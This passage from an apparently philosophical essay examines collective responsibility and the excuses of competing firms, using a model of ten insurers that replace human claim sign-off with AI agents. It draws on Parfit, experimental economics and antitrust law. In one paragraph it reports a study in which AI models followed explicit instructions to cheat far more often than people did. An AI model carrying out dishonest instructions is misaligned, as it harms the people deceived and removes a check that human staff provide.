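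Responsibility can also be fragmented, which means that several people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Braham and van Hees describe a hiring committee choosing between two social choice theorists, Ben and Alice, and an econometrician, Charlie. The vote is tied three ways, and the chair's casting vote gives Ben the job. A member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for its hiring a man. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for its hiring a man, but not for its hiring a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

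They prove that, with at least three possible outcomes, a procedure that never produces a void or fragmentation must have a dictator. They would rather accept fragmentation, because a void lets culpable managers off and gives nobody a reason to prevent a repeat. Their preference seems right for the insurers. Under the avoidance test, each insurer is responsible for the claims its own agent mishandled, and all ten are responsible for the shared breakdown. Their responsibility differs in detail, but the public can still hold someone responsible for the feature it cares about most.

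Fragmentation differs from diffusion, in which several agents are responsible for the same thing. Naumov (2026), in *Responsible Mechanism Design*, generally regards diffusion as a flaw, because people who share responsibility may each wait for the others to act. In his simplified model of the Uber self-driving car crash that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg, the autopilot hands control to the human driver shortly before the crash, and both are responsible. If only the human could decide when to take over, the human alone would be responsible for a crash that followed. That would remove the diffusion, but it could leave a person with all the blame for a situation the software had helped create. Peer oversight, which Naumov helped develop, deliberately makes several agents responsible for the same harm. Whether sharing responsibility is a safeguard or a weakness probably depends on whether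 the people who share it can see what the others are doing.

### The result, or one's own part in it?

The avoidance and prevention tests are both based on the principle that people are responsible only if they "could have done otherwise". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated this principle in 1969 and gave counterexamples to it. Even those who accept it have to decide whether the agent must have been able to avoid the result or only the agent's own part in it. No insurer is responsible on the first reading, but every insurer with a reasonable alternative is responsible on the second.

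One reason for requiring power over the result is that it seems unfair to hold a firm, such as an insurer, responsible for a breakdown it could not have stopped. The requirement also directs attention to those who could have stopped it, such as a regulator with a veto or an owner of five firms.

The main objection to this requirement is that it lets people escape responsibility by having accomplices. A sniper who shoots a victim alone is responsible, but if two snipers shoot at once, neither could have saved the victim by holding fire, so neither is responsible under the prevention test. Mohsen and Naumov, who use that test, acknowledge the problem with an example in which three people all vote to kill a cat when two votes would have been enough. They accept that most people would hold all three responsible.

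The comparison with snipers is imperfect because shooting someone is wrong whatever anyone else does, whereas dropping sign-off causes no shared harm until five other firms have also done it. Braham and van Hees make a similar point about the pasture, where letting cattle graze is not wrong in itself. But this difference affects only whether the insurer did wrong, and even if it did, it would not be responsible under the prevention test. An insurer that knows nine others have dropped sign-off also knows what its own decision will add to.

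Whether the firm could have avoided its own part is a better test of blame than whether it could have prevented the result. Power over the result matters more for forward-looking responsibility, since it makes little sense to give a firm the duty of preventing a harm it can't prevent. A single insurer can be to blame for joining in even if it never had a duty to stop the other nine. It is still an open question whether anyone can fairly expect it to give up 4 units of business to stay out of a harm that will happen anyway.

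## The excuses of competing firms and states

An insurer that dropped human sign-off after its nine rivals had done so could have refused, but it would have lost 4 units of business and prevented none of the harm. Its managers could defend the decision with justifications, which claim that it was right or at least permissible, or with excuses, which concede that it was wrong but deny some or all of the firm's blame. Thompson's list of officials' excuses includes most of the ones that competing firms use, but some are much better than others.

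### "Someone else would have done it"

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes Andrew Fastow, who helped hide Enron's losses as its chief financial officer, as saying that if he had refused, the company would have found another CFO. He added that this didn't excuse him. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then a British minister, used the same argument against members of parliament who wanted to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia, saying that other Western countries would rapidly fill the space. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site on ethics, reports that Elon Musk has said that as long as someone is going to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), he might as well try to be first.

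As an argument, the excuse runs as follows:

1. If the firm had refused, the same harm would have happened.
2. An act that makes no difference to a harm harms nobody.
3. A firm doesn't deserve blame for a harm if its own act harmed nobody.

Once all ten insurers have delegated, Premise 1 is true of each of them. Derek Parfit attacked the rest of the argument with a case like that of the two snipers. Two men shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither man's shot made things worse for the victim, so the argument clears them both, which is very hard to believe. Parfit's *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984) argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Petersson's *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* describes the mistake as thinking that only the effects of the particular act are relevant.

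Parfit held that the set of acts that matters is that of the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. With two gunmen, that group is both of them, but with ten insurers it is any five, so every insurer belongs to many of the 252 overlapping groups. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit assumed there was an easy, practical way to get from the total effects of a set of acts to responsibility for single ones, and the example of the ten insurers supports this objection.

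Parfit then changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that the mistake had been his own, and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. He now thought blame depended on what each person had reason to believe and was trying to do. If neither gunman knew about the other, each was attempting murder and deserves a murderer's blame. If they agreed to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would. If each knew that the other would fire, we have to ask why each fired too.

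The insurers are in this last position, and their motive is to keep 4 units of business. Parfit thought that people in such cases should aim for the better outcome if there is any chance that enough others will do the same, as long as they lose nothing by trying. If a lone refuser would lose something without achieving anything, refusing makes the outcome slightly worse, and the case becomes a coordination problem.

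An insurer that refuses to delegate gives up 4 units, but its nine rivals keep them, so the ten firms' scores add up to −30 whether the tenth firm delegates or refuses. Someone who cared equally about all ten firms would therefore see no overall loss in refusing, and a small chance that exactly four others would refuse too would be reason enough to refuse. That changes if delegating also saves money, because a lone refusal would then lose the saving.

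*Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's 1984 view, and suggests that people's intentions determine whether they act wrongly in these cases. This would distinguish an insurer that dropped sign-off reluctantly, while pressing for a rule to restore it everywhere, from one that was glad of the excuse. It seems a reasonable way to assign degrees of blame, although a board's intentions are harder to establish than a gunman's.

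#### "Better us than them"

Some people in AI companies accept that advanced AI might cause human extinction, but argue that less careful companies would build it anyway, and that a careful company at the front can do safety research and press for regulation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this kind of question when he joined Anthropic in 2025, and conceded that the ethics could get complicated. One critic replied that he had ignored the obvious option of opposing the company and working for an international treaty.

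Other critics compare the argument to an excuse for murder. If several people are planning to kill Bob, you may not kill him yourself, even by a method slightly less likely to work. Defenders compare the company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The critics answer that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and the public has not consented to this risk. They also dispute premise 1, because if a company gave up a business worth billions for fear of causing human extinction, the news might frighten the public and its rivals' staff enough to slow the others down.

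The surgeon comparison shows that reducing a risk can justify taking part in it, but a company that offers this justification needs evidence that it does reduce the risk. Johnson defended arms sales in the same way, by saying that other suppliers would have fewer scruples. Falk and colleagues suspect that such claims are often mere excuses. An insurer that used this defence would have to show that it checks its agents better than its rivals do, or that it has used its position to get a rule that binds everyone.

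#### Do people act on the excuse?

Falk and colleagues offered 252 people, mostly students in Bonn, €10 each to let laboratory mice die. The mice were surplus animals that would all have died without the experiment, but subjects learned this only afterwards. Of the 124 people who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing each other's choices, and if any member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. In these groups 58.6% took it (p = 0.04), and no group saved its mice.

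People who thought their choice was unlikely to decide the outcome were more likely to take the money. The researchers estimated from the subjects' choices and beliefs that only 8.9% would have let eight mice die for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. If that estimate is roughly right, the laboratory groups produced an outcome that most subjects would not have chosen on their own.

A second experiment replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. The share of people who took the money rose from 39.7% among those deciding alone to 58.3% in groups. When the groups unexpectedly had to choose again, after learning that someone had destroyed the donation, the share rose by another 12.5 percentage points. Choosing again made almost no difference to people deciding alone. In groups whose members chose in turn, nearly everyone took the money once an earlier member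 had done so. Likewise, the last four insurers have every reason to follow the sixth.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman tested the excuse more directly in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*. Their subjects could profit from trades that cancelled donations for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could trade only one unit, so a refusal could reduce the total number of trades. In another, every trader could serve the whole market, so someone else could make any trade that one person refused. In the first market, 16% of subjects tried to make trades with tiny gains and comparatively large harm, compared with 83% in the second. When each person could trade three units but a refusal could still reduce the total, the figure rose only to 32%, so the number of units was not the main cause.

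Subjects considered the trades about equally inappropriate in all three markets. Being replaceable changed what they did much more than what they thought was right. People seem willing to rely on this excuse even for conduct they still think is wrong, which is a reason to distrust it when a firm uses it to defend itself.

### "Our part was too small to matter"

Each of ten equal insurers could say that it was only a tenth of the market. Parfit rejected this way of measuring a contribution, which he called the "share-of-the-total" view, and argued that we should ask what difference an act makes compared with the alternatives. By that test, a tenth is the wrong measure. If exactly six insurers delegate, each one's decision determines whether the harm occurs, and if all ten delegate, no single insurer's decision makes a difference.

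In a better version of the excuse, the firm claims that its act made no noticeable difference to anyone and that unnoticeable differences don't matter morally. Parfit's best-known reply is the case of the harmless torturers. In the version retold by the New Statesman, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of all thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, and together they leave the victims in agony. If unnoticeable differences don't matter morally, no torturer does anything wrong, which Parfit called absurd.

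In his 1988 draft, Parfit preferred to explain why each torturer acts wrongly by looking at that torturer's own act. A tiny increase in pain for each of a thousand people adds up to a large amount of pain. He also asked whether it matters where the rest of the victims' pain comes from. Suppose a torturer's nephew finds the machines already half primed, either by other torturers, in which case he is acting with them, or by lightning, in which case he is acting alone. The victims suffer the same either way, so Parfit thought the objection to pressing the button was the same too. On this view, an insurer should ask what its own decision adds to the existing risk, whether that risk comes from its rivals or from the weather.

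*Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* suggests that someone who would inflict a tiny harm on each of many people could, in some cases, be liable to be killed in their defence. Few people would go that far, but the suggestion shows that the small size of each effect does little to settle whether the harm can be excused.

Still, adding very little is different from adding nothing. In another of Parfit's cases, people pour pints of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert. As long as the cart has room, each pint gives every man one more drop. Once it is full, another pint overflows. Under the sharp threshold in the ten-firm example, the seventh insurer adds nothing to the harm, like someone pouring into a full cart. If breakdowns instead get somewhat worse with each insurer that delegates, the seventh does add to the harm, and with only ten firms its contribution is large.

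#### Kagan, Nefsky and Kutz

Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that a small chance of making a large difference can be reason enough to act. Buying one chicken probably doesn't change how many chickens a shop orders. But if the shop orders another 25 after every 25 sales, each purchase has about a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 birds, so its expected effect is one more chicken ordered. Ignoring small chances is another error Parfit warned against, and *Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell 2021) devotes a section to it.

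The same calculation applies to the insurers. A firm is pivotal if exactly five of its nine rivals delegate, in which case its refusal saves the ten firms a total of 30 units. If it thinks each rival independently has a 50% chance of delegating, its chance of being pivotal is about 25%, and refusing prevents an expected loss of 7.4 units. If it thinks each rival has a 90% chance of delegating, its chance of being pivotal falls to about 0.7%, and the expected loss prevented falls to 0.22 units.

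Suppose delegating also saves the firm 1 unit. Refusing is then clearly worthwhile for the industry in the first case but not in the second, unless the harm to the public exceeds about 100 units. On Kagan's argument, the excuse is therefore very weak early on, when rivals' choices are uncertain, and much stronger once nearly everyone is sure to delegate. Rivals watch one another, so their choices are not really independent, and a firm may have a better chance of influencing the result than calculated.

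Kagan claimed that if many acts together make a noticeable difference, at least one of them must make a noticeable difference by itself. Julia Nefsky replied in 2012 that this doesn't follow, because the boundary between one level of pain and the next may be vague. In later work she proposed that an act can help to prevent a harm without making a difference by itself, provided that it is still open whether the harm will happen. It is still open when the first insurers choose, but not when the tenth chooses after the other nine have delegated and won't change their minds.

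In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argued instead that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference they make. His example was the bombing of Dresden, where the fires would have been about as bad if any one airman had not taken part. The argument fits the staff of one insurer well, because the claims director who wrote the plan and the engineer who connected the agent were both taking part in the firm's project. Neither can escape accountability by saying that a colleague would have managed without them.

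Kutz's account fits the ten insurers less well, because rivals don't share a project. He recognised that it was harder to apply to harms of this kind, such as pollution from millions of cars. But if the insurers lobbied together against a rule requiring human sign-off, they would share a project, and even the smallest member of the lobby would be complicit in it.

### "Competition forced us"

A firm that makes this excuse admits it did something wrong, but claims that refusing would have harmed it more than anyone could reasonably expect it to accept. The law has two defences of roughly this kind. Duress covers someone who commits a crime because another person threatens them with death or serious injury. Necessity covers someone who breaks the law to avoid a greater evil, like a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard.

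Duress is a poor comparison because a person who threatens you wants you to give in, whereas the insurer's rivals would much rather it refused. Each of them would then keep an extra 4/9 of a unit. Necessity is closer because the pressure comes from circumstances. But the hiker avoids a loss that would otherwise happen, while the insurer only moves its loss onto nine other firms.

The pressure is still real, because a firm that refuses alone ends at −7 instead of −3, and refusing will destroy it if it goes bankrupt below −5. Whether the threat of bankruptcy excuses the firm depends partly on how bankruptcy would affect people. Shareholders would lose their investment and staff would lose their jobs, but nobody would die, and customers could move to another insurer. Avoiding those losses might excuse a firm for adding to a risk of delayed payments, but it wouldn't excuse adding to a risk of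 deaths.

A plea of duress also fails if there was a reasonable way out. The insurer can't keep its customers by refusing alone, but it can ask the regulator to require sign-off at every insurer, which would leave it at 0. A firm that never asked can say that competition forced it to delegate, but it can't use competition to excuse its failure to ask.

The excuse of having been forced is much better for some of the ten firms than for others, and it is best for those whose refusal would prevent the least. The first to delegate would have stayed at 0 if it had refused, so it was seeking an advantage. The sixth is under some pressure, because it stands at −2.2, but by delegating it gains only 1 and leaves the other nine worse off by 31 in total. The tenth has the best excuse, since it would otherwise end at −7 and its refusal would prevent nothing.

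#### Firms that helped start the race

Criminal law is strict with people who bring pressure on themselves. In *R v Hasan* (2005), the House of Lords held that people can't plead duress if they chose to associate with criminals and should have foreseen the risk of threats. By the same reasoning, an insurer that dropped sign-off early, knowing that others would have to follow, has a weak excuse for later dropping further checks to keep up with them.

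AI developers have a similar problem. Ethics Unwrapped notes that critics have accused OpenAI of creating an "AI arms race" by releasing products so quickly, and that Microsoft called the pace of its own chatbot release "frantic". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked Congress to regulate AI. Asking for a rule counts in a company's favour, because most competitors neglect this way out of the race, but it counts for much less if the company opposes the rule once someone drafts it.

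#### When the competitor is a state

States can point to a graver threat than lost customers. A country that falls behind a hostile rival may lose a war, and no regulator can impose the same limits on both. A government that says it would accept guardrails on AI, provided they did not leave it far behind its main rival, is offering a conditional excuse. If its only objection is that the rival might not adopt them, the obvious next step is to find out whether the rival would accept equivalent ones, and a government that doesn't try is relying on an assumption it hasn't tested.

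According to Ethics Unwrapped, the United States and Nazi Germany were both extremely unlikely to give up the atomic bomb on moral grounds during the Second World War. Fear of a German bomb was a serious reason to start the American project. By the end of 1944, the Allies had good evidence that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but most of his colleagues stayed. A state that justifies a project by pointing to a rival has to keep checking that the rival is still competing, because people can easily want to finish the work even after the original threat has passed.

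#### Does competition weaken restraint?

Firms might also argue that competition makes people worse, so we should expect less of them. The best-known evidence is an earlier mouse experiment. Falk and Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013) compared people who decided alone whether to take money instead of saving a mouse with people who bargained over the mouse in a market. About 46% of those deciding alone accepted €10. According to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013), 72% were willing to trade when one buyer faced one seller. With nine sellers and seven buyers, 76% were, and the average price of a mouse's life fell to €5.10.

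Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that people in the market had ten rounds to trade, while those deciding alone chose once. They repeated the comparison with donations for leprosy surgery in place of mice and found nearly the same gap, with 41.2% giving in alone and 74.5% in the market. They then varied the market and the number of rounds separately. With one round, 41.2% gave in without a market and 41.8% with one. With ten rounds, the figures were 69.4% and 74.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. The original measure counted anyone who gave in even once, so people with ten chances looked less moral.

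The replication thus confirmed the numbers but not the explanation. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran all the experiments with 18,123 participants in total. On average, competition made behaviour worse by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the true effect varied between designs by about twice that amount. One design found significant evidence that competition improved behaviour. A firm can still say that competition made refusing expensive, but these results give little support to the idea that competition overwhelms people's moral judgement.

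### "We could not have known"

A firm isn't to blame for a harm it could not have foreseen even with reasonable care. Of the four excuses, only this one clears a firm completely whenever its factual claim is true. Firms therefore have good reason to use it, but public warnings make it harder to use honestly.

In May 2023 more than 350 executives and engineers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ethics Unwrapped lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the people who signed this or a similar letter that year. These three can't plausibly claim that a disaster caused by advanced AI was unimaginable. An insurer is in a different position, because a warning about extinction doesn't cover claims handling and no firm can investigate every alarming forecast. The insurer has a duty to find out more when a warning is vague,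 and a duty to act when it is specific, such as a report that six of the ten insurers no longer check their agents' work.

Firms may also say that the experts disagreed, but uncertainty is a poor excuse when a safer option is available. Experts did disagree. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, more than a third saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the rest saw a smaller chance. Parfit describes a case in which ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, each equally likely. Closing either of two floodgates would save all ten or kill all ten, depending on where they are, while closing a third would save nine in either case. We should close the third, even though we know that one of the other two would be better. Similarly, a firm that doesn't know whether full delegation is safe can keep human sign-off for large claims.

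Underestimating how much competitors use AI may be a good excuse. Most firms in the European Central Bank study did so. An insurer that honestly believed only two rivals had dropped sign-off would have had reason to think the harm was far off. If it had made some effort to find out, it would be less to blame than an insurer that knew of five. A public register of insurers that had dropped sign-off would remove this excuse at little cost.

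#### Ignorance by design

People sometimes arrange not to know about wrongdoing that benefits them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report, and about half when they chose example data to train the machine. Only about 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them get a dishonest result without spelling out the lie.

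Part of that drop may come from how the researchers scored the choices, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest and even a slight turn towards profit counted as partial cheating. But the main findings held when they looked at the reported rolls instead. An insurer does something similar to setting the dial when it tells its agent to cut the cost of claims by 10% without saying which claims to refuse. It can truthfully say that nobody ordered the agent to reject valid claims, but it chose an instruction that lets it say this.

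The researchers also compared how people and AI models responded to written instructions to cheat as much as possible. People obeyed about 25% to 40% of the instructions, even though they lost money by refusing. The AI models obeyed about 60% in a tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. These were older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison still suggests that a firm that replaces claims handlers with AI agents may lose employees who would have refused a bad order or warned managers about it. That would weaken the firm's excuse that nobody warned it, because it removed the people most likely to do so.

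Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite effect in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. That game resembles the ten firms' situation more than a dice-rolling task does. What people delegate and how they give the instructions probably matter more than whether they delegate.

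### What laboratory subjects can show about firms

Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers who made anonymous choices for small sums. An insurer's managers spend other people's money, have legal duties to shareholders and customers, and may have to defend their decisions years later. Having lawyers and leaving records should make firms more careful, but spending other people's money should make them less careful, because managers can say that the money was never theirs to give up.

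The rules of the experiments also differ from the insurers' situation. In the mouse groups, one person taking the money was enough to kill all eight mice, so the mice survived only if everyone refused. The insurers' shared harm is prevented if just five of the ten refuse, which ought to be easier. But a refusing subject gave up €10, while a refusing insurer might go out of business.

The experiments are most useful as evidence that people act on these excuses even when very little is at stake, which makes it harder to believe that firms use them only under extreme pressure. But they don't show whether the excuses are valid. The finding that 83% of traders took harmful trades when someone else would have done so shows only that the excuse is tempting.

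### Which excuses work?

| Excuse | Removes blame | Reduces blame | What the firm still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else would have done it | Rarely, unless the firm can show that taking part reduced the harm | If the firm took part reluctantly and had good reason to think the harm certain | Support a rule that binds its rivals too |
| Our part was too small | If both the likely effect and the chance of being pivotal were negligible, and the firm joined no common project | If the effect was small but real | Stop adding to the harm where it can, and support a common limit |
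| Competition forced us | If refusing would have ruined the firm, the harm to others was less serious and there was no other way out | If the loss was heavy but survivable, and the firm didn't help start the race | Seek an agreement or a rule |
| We could not have known | If a careful firm would not have foreseen the harm | If warnings existed but were vague | Investigate, and act once it knows |

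A firm that uses several of these excuses at once may contradict itself. An insurer that says the harm would have happened anyway has to believe that at least six of its rivals would have delegated. If it also says it could not have foreseen the harm, it must have expected fewer to delegate, or not known what six delegations would do. Its board minutes should show which it believed at the time.

The first three excuses also concern only the decision to delegate. An insurer loses almost none of the 4 units by asking the regulator for a common rule, and no rival can ask on its behalf. An insurer with a good excuse for dropping sign-off may therefore have none for failing to ask. Whether the ten insurers share a duty to organise is a separate question.

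## Whether rivals can be responsible together

An insurer can be to blame for a decision even if each of its directors has a good excuse. Many philosophers explain this by treating the company as a group agent, a group with procedures for making and acting on its own decisions. If the ten insurers together formed a group agent, we could blame the industry for the shared harm without asking what difference each firm made. The insurers are not a group agent, but they may still be to blame for failing to organise.

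### What makes a company an agent

The philosopher Peter French distinguished mere collections of people from organisations whose identity doesn't depend on who belongs to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* lists three features that he thought made organisations suitable targets for blame: a way of choosing joint action, enforced rules of conduct stricter than those of the wider community, and defined roles that give people particular powers. States have all three, and so do insurers, which have boards, staff rules and jobs such as claims director.

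In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit start from the idea that any agent needs beliefs, aims, and the ability to act on its aims in light of its beliefs. A group that forms its beliefs simply by counting votes can end up with inconsistent ones. Suppose an insurer's three directors agree to drop human sign-off only if the AI agents are accurate enough, staff could stop the agents quickly, and the firm would lose many customers by waiting.

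| | Accurate enough? | Quick to stop? | Costly to wait? | Drop sign-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Greg | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Helen | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the three conditions, yet every director opposes the decision that follows from them. A board that adopted all four majority views would contradict itself. It can avoid this by voting only on the conditions, but then it will drop sign-off even though every director opposes doing so. List and Pettit think a group that has to act consistently over time must sometimes hold views its members don't share, so they count it as an agent rather than just a convenient name for its members. They think it can also be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

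Sceptics have long rejected collective responsibility. H. D. Lewis called it "barbarous" in 1948, and R. S. Downie argued in 1969 that groups can't have moral faults because they don't make moral choices. The board's vote to drop sign-off is a fairly good reply to Downie, because it was a choice and it is hard to say that any individual director made it.

### Pettit's "problem of no hands"

In a 2007 paper, Pettit used the same pattern of votes to argue that a group can be responsible when none of its members is. Three co-workers vote on whether to give up some pay for a safety device. Each opposes the sacrifice for a different reason, but each condition for it wins a majority, so they lose the pay. If their spouses complain, each worker can say that they opposed it and could not have foreseen the result of the procedure. Pettit concludes that the spouses can blame only the group. He also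 considers this a practical problem, because people could arrange to benefit from a harm while escaping blame for it.

Braham and van Hees reply that Pettit leaves out the deciding fact, whether the workers could reasonably have voted against their own beliefs. If they could, each could have avoided contributing to the result by voting no on every condition, so all three are responsible. If honest voting was the only reasonable option, none of them is responsible, and Pettit is right. Braham and van Hees are more willing to expect tactical votes on questions of value than on questions of fact, especially when the voters are there as experts. They also mention Frank Hindriks's objection that we can hold people accountable for their mistaken beliefs.

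The insurer's directors have a weaker excuse than Pettit's workers. Each of them could have blocked the decision by changing one vote. Greg, for example, was one of only two directors in the majority on accuracy. They could also have blocked it without lying, because anyone who noticed the pattern could have asked for a final vote on the decision itself. Pettit's claim therefore seems true of some groups, but directors who understand their board's voting rules can seldom use it as an excuse.

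### Why an industry is not an agent

Even if Pettit is right about companies, his argument doesn't extend to the ten insurers, because they never vote on anything together. They have no procedure for making joint decisions, no code they can enforce against one another, and no shared offices. French observed that some things are true only of groups, such as that they disband. The ten insurers can't disband, because they never formed a group. A market does survive when one firm leaves and another enters, but that doesn't make it the kind of group that can be responsible, since a queue also survives changes in who is standing in it.

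A trade association with a board and rules could be a group agent. It would then be an eleventh agent alongside the insurers, responsible for its own lobbying and advice but not for decisions its members made separately. The leading AI states are in the same position as the insurers. The United States and China are each group agents, but together they don't form a single body that anyone can question or fine.

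Some philosophers set a lower standard. Joel Feinberg's idea of solidarity requires members to care strongly about one another's interests, which rival insurers don't. Larry May and Raimo Tuomela think even a mob can be responsible if some members do damage and others help or fail to stop them. This is closer to the insurers' case, but Tuomela's rioters act as members of the mob, whereas each insurer tries to take the others' customers.

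AI doesn't turn the industry into an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compared companies with AI systems, since both can be non-human agents that pursue goals, and tentatively argued that some AI systems could bear responsibility as companies do. He suggested that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if engineers have designed them to act as moral agents or somebody has accepted liability. That rule would help a customer whose claim one insurer's AI agent had wrongly rejected, but it wouldn't establish who was responsible for a breakdown caused by ten insurers each deploying an AI agent.

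Philosophers disagree about whether collective responsibility can fill the gap Matthias described. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Smith 2022) offers a new account meant to help with both that gap and the problem of many hands. Isaac Taylor (2024) found the existing accounts to be of limited use. Some don't apply to the people involved with an AI system, and others establish a kind of responsibility too weak to solve the problems caused by having nobody to blame. Taylor's conclusion seems too pessimistic about a single insurer, which has a board to question and money to pay claimants. But it fits the ten insurers well, because the accounts that require an organised group don't apply to them.

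### Blame for failing to organise

Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be responsible. In her examples, strangers watch an attack that none of them could stop alone but several could stop together. Held thought we could blame them if any reasonable person would have seen what to do. When people can see that they need to act together but not how, she blamed them for "failing to transform" themselves into an organised group that could decide. In one such case, three strangers find a man trapped in a collapsed building and disagree about how to free him until he dies.

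Stanley Bates replied in 1971 that such strangers aren't a random collection, because they face the same emergency and can talk to one another. His point makes Held's argument easier to apply to the insurers, who know who their rivals are, have staff who can write to them, and have months to act instead of minutes. Any five of them could prevent the harm by refusing to delegate, so it isn't clear which ones should. But their scores make it obvious that they need some common arrangement, so Held could blame them for not making one. In a real industry the need would be less clear, because nobody would know that the harm began at exactly six firms.

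Held's argument is less helpful when some of the ten have tried to organise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers on collective responsibility agree that members who openly resist shouldn't be blamed. Juha Räikkä partly disagrees because he thinks opposing a bad practice clears people of blame only if they can do so without supporting another bad practice. An insurer that delegates while campaigning for a rule against delegation would probably fail his test, even though it has done more than its silent rivals.

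Stephanie Collins handles this case better by assigning duties to each member. In *Group Duties* (2019) and earlier work, she argues that only agents can have duties, so the ten insurers have no joint duty to prevent the harm. But each insurer can have its own duty to take steps towards forming a group that could prevent it, and to respond to the others' steps. Once the group exists, it has the duty to prevent the harm, and its members have duties to do their parts.

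On this account, an insurer that writes to the other nine proposing a common rule and gets no reply has done much of what it should, while the nine that ignored the letter have not. The weakness is that an insurer might write such a letter only for the record, expecting the proposal to fail. Willingness to sign an agreement with penalties is a better test of sincerity.

### A pact between five firms

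Suppose five of the ten insurers agree to keep human sign-off and the other five delegate. The shared harm doesn't occur.

| Situation | Each firm that keeps sign-off | Each firm that delegates |
|---|---|---|
| All ten delegate | – | −3 |
| Five keep to a pact | −2.2 | 2.2 |
| One of the five breaks the pact | −5.7 | −1.2 |
| All ten keep sign-off | 0 | – |

The five signatories each do about 0.8 better than if everyone delegated, but any of them can gain another 1 by breaking the pact and delegating. The other four would then delegate too, leaving all ten firms at −3.

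If the same payoffs recur in every period, the prospect of that collapse gives the firms some reason to keep their word. If the others notice a breach after one period and respond by delegating for good, the firm that broke the pact gains 1 at once and loses 7/9 in every later period. If it values each period at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses are now worth (7/9) × *d*/(1 − *d*) to it. They outweigh the gain when *d* is above 9/16, or about 56%. A patient insurer would therefore keep to the pact, but one that expected to be out of business within a year might not. A deposit of more than 1, forfeited by any firm that drops sign-off, would deter both from breaking the pact.

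Getting firms to join is harder. Every insurer would rather be one of the five outsiders, at 2.2, than one of the five signatories, at −2.2. The pact could take effect only once five firms have signed, but each firm would still prefer to wait for others to sign. The outsiders could solve this by each paying 2.2 to a signatory, which would bring all ten firms to 0. An outsider would be better off paying than letting the pact collapse, which would lose it about 5.2.

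The firms could instead agree to a pact that takes effect only if all ten sign. No firm would then gain by waiting, because each would be choosing between 0 and −3. However, any one firm could block the pact. A firm would also gain 4 instead of 1 by breaking it, since a single breach wouldn't cause the harm, so the deposit would have to be larger. A ten-firm pact is fairer than a five-firm pact but harder to keep. Both need penalties and require competitors to agree to limit how they compete.

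### When the law may forbid the pact

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The insurers' pact would deny customers the quick settlements that made them switch. Courts judge many agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their harms and benefits to competition, but condemn the most blatant restraints without doing so.

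Rivals who agree to limit competition may not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. The insurers would be making almost the same argument as the engineers.

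AI developers now face this problem. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly, and that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. The Associated Press reporter Huamani (2026) wrote in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei wanted the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

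Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of common federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that an OpenAI executive confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Amodei and Altman could both be right, about different activities. Companies can probably compare safety tests without an exemption, but agreeing on how fast to release better models carries much more legal risk.

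#### The subscribers' lawsuit

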